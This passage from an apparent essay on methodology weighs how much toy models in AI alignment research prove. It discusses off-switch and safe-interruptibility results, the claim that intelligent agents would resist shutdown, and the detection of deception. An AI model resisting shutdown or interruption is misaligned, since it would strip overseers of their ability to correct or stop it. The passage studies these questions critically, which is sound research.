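Most toy models in alignment seem to be of this kind. Nobody has a well-confirmed theory of the goals or habits that training gives a large network, so nobody can calculate how the off-switch theorem's result changes when a language model replaces the robot. A defender could say that the omitted details, such as pre-training, don't matter, but that claim needs evidence, just as the claim that income doesn't matter in Schelling's model would.

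A how-possibly explanation can still be a useful start. Reutlinger and colleagues describe an economic model in which randomly chosen pairs of agents pool all their money and split it at random. Letting the agents save some of their money made the model fit real income data better. Alignment researchers can improve their models in the same way, by replacing one unrealistic assumption at a time and checking how the results change.

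However, added realism can make a model harder to understand. A model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents is much closer to reality than Schelling's, but Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that researchers can grasp anything so complicated.

To show how something actually happens in a large system, researchers have to find the toy mechanism in that system. Kantamneni and Tegmark came fairly close to doing this for addition in GPT-J.

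### What a success or a failure proves

A toy counterexample can refute a universal claim. Orseau and Armstrong's idealized agent, though nobody could build it, refuted the claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents would resist shutdown, but not the weaker claim that most would. A toy success proves only that a method can work under the conditions the designer chose. Finding out how many of those conditions the method needs takes further experiments.

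Looking only at famous successes makes toy work seem more reliable than it is. Suppose researchers publish 100 toy solutions and three come into regular use. Someone who traces today's methods back to their origins will find those three and miss the other 97.

A list of successes and refutations would leave out abandoned and inconclusive work, such as Richard Möhn's 2017 experiment on interruptibility. Möhn used a standard task in which a learner balances a pole on a cart, and he interrupted the learner whenever the cart went too far to the right. *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* first reported that interruptions made Sarsa spend 4 to 6 times as long on the left, and Q-learning 2 to 3 times. Möhn then withdrew his conclusions because the data looked much less clear after some corrections.

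Citations aren't good evidence of influence either, since a paper can cite a toy result without using it or use one without citing it. Reuse of a specific part is better evidence, as when "Direct Preference Optimization" reused the comparison formula from 2017.

In the same MIRI essay, Yudkowsky claims that most safety researchers work on problems where they can appear to succeed, and that they couldn't recognize real progress if it happened. This goes too far, since researchers did notice when simple classifiers outperformed sparse autoencoders. But that task had known answers, and it is much harder to tell whether anyone has solved a problem that doesn't yet occur in any existing system.

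### What researchers and funders asked for in 2025

In late 2025 Neel Nanda, first author of the modular-addition study, announced that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real problem. It also advises researchers to design new methods only after simple ones, such as prompting, have failed. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda emphasized safety problems that researchers can study on today's models. Proxy tasks can be small, so this approach doesn't rule out toy models, but under it, completely understanding a small network is no longer enough.

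Christopher Potts of Stanford defends interpretability against its skeptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, but he makes a similar criticism. He wants researchers to analyze problems that matter. He thinks they too often choose only toy problems that illustrate a method and hope somebody else will find an important use for it.

Funders were still interested in toy models. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, and its announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, lists toy models for interpretability among them. A large funder therefore considered such work promising, but that isn't evidence that it succeeds.

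### Questions to ask about a new toy result

- *Which assumption does the work?* Remove the assumptions one at a time and see when the result disappears. In the off-switch game, for example, the crucial assumption is the robot's uncertainty.
- *Does the real training process meet that assumption?* Look at the code and records of an actual training run. For safe interruptibility, these would reveal whether interrupted runs enter the training data and which action each update gives credit to.
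- *What is the first larger setting in which the result could fail?* Choose the setting, and decide what would count as failure, before running the test. For an impact penalty, it could be an office task where the agent can harm a customer without limiting its own options. The method fails if the penalty stays near zero when the harm occurs.
- *What simple method must it beat?* Run both on the same test, and put as much effort into tuning the simple one. A new way to detect deception should find more cases than logistic regression on the same activations, at the same rate of false alarms. A new way to prevent side effects should do better than an instruction to ask first.
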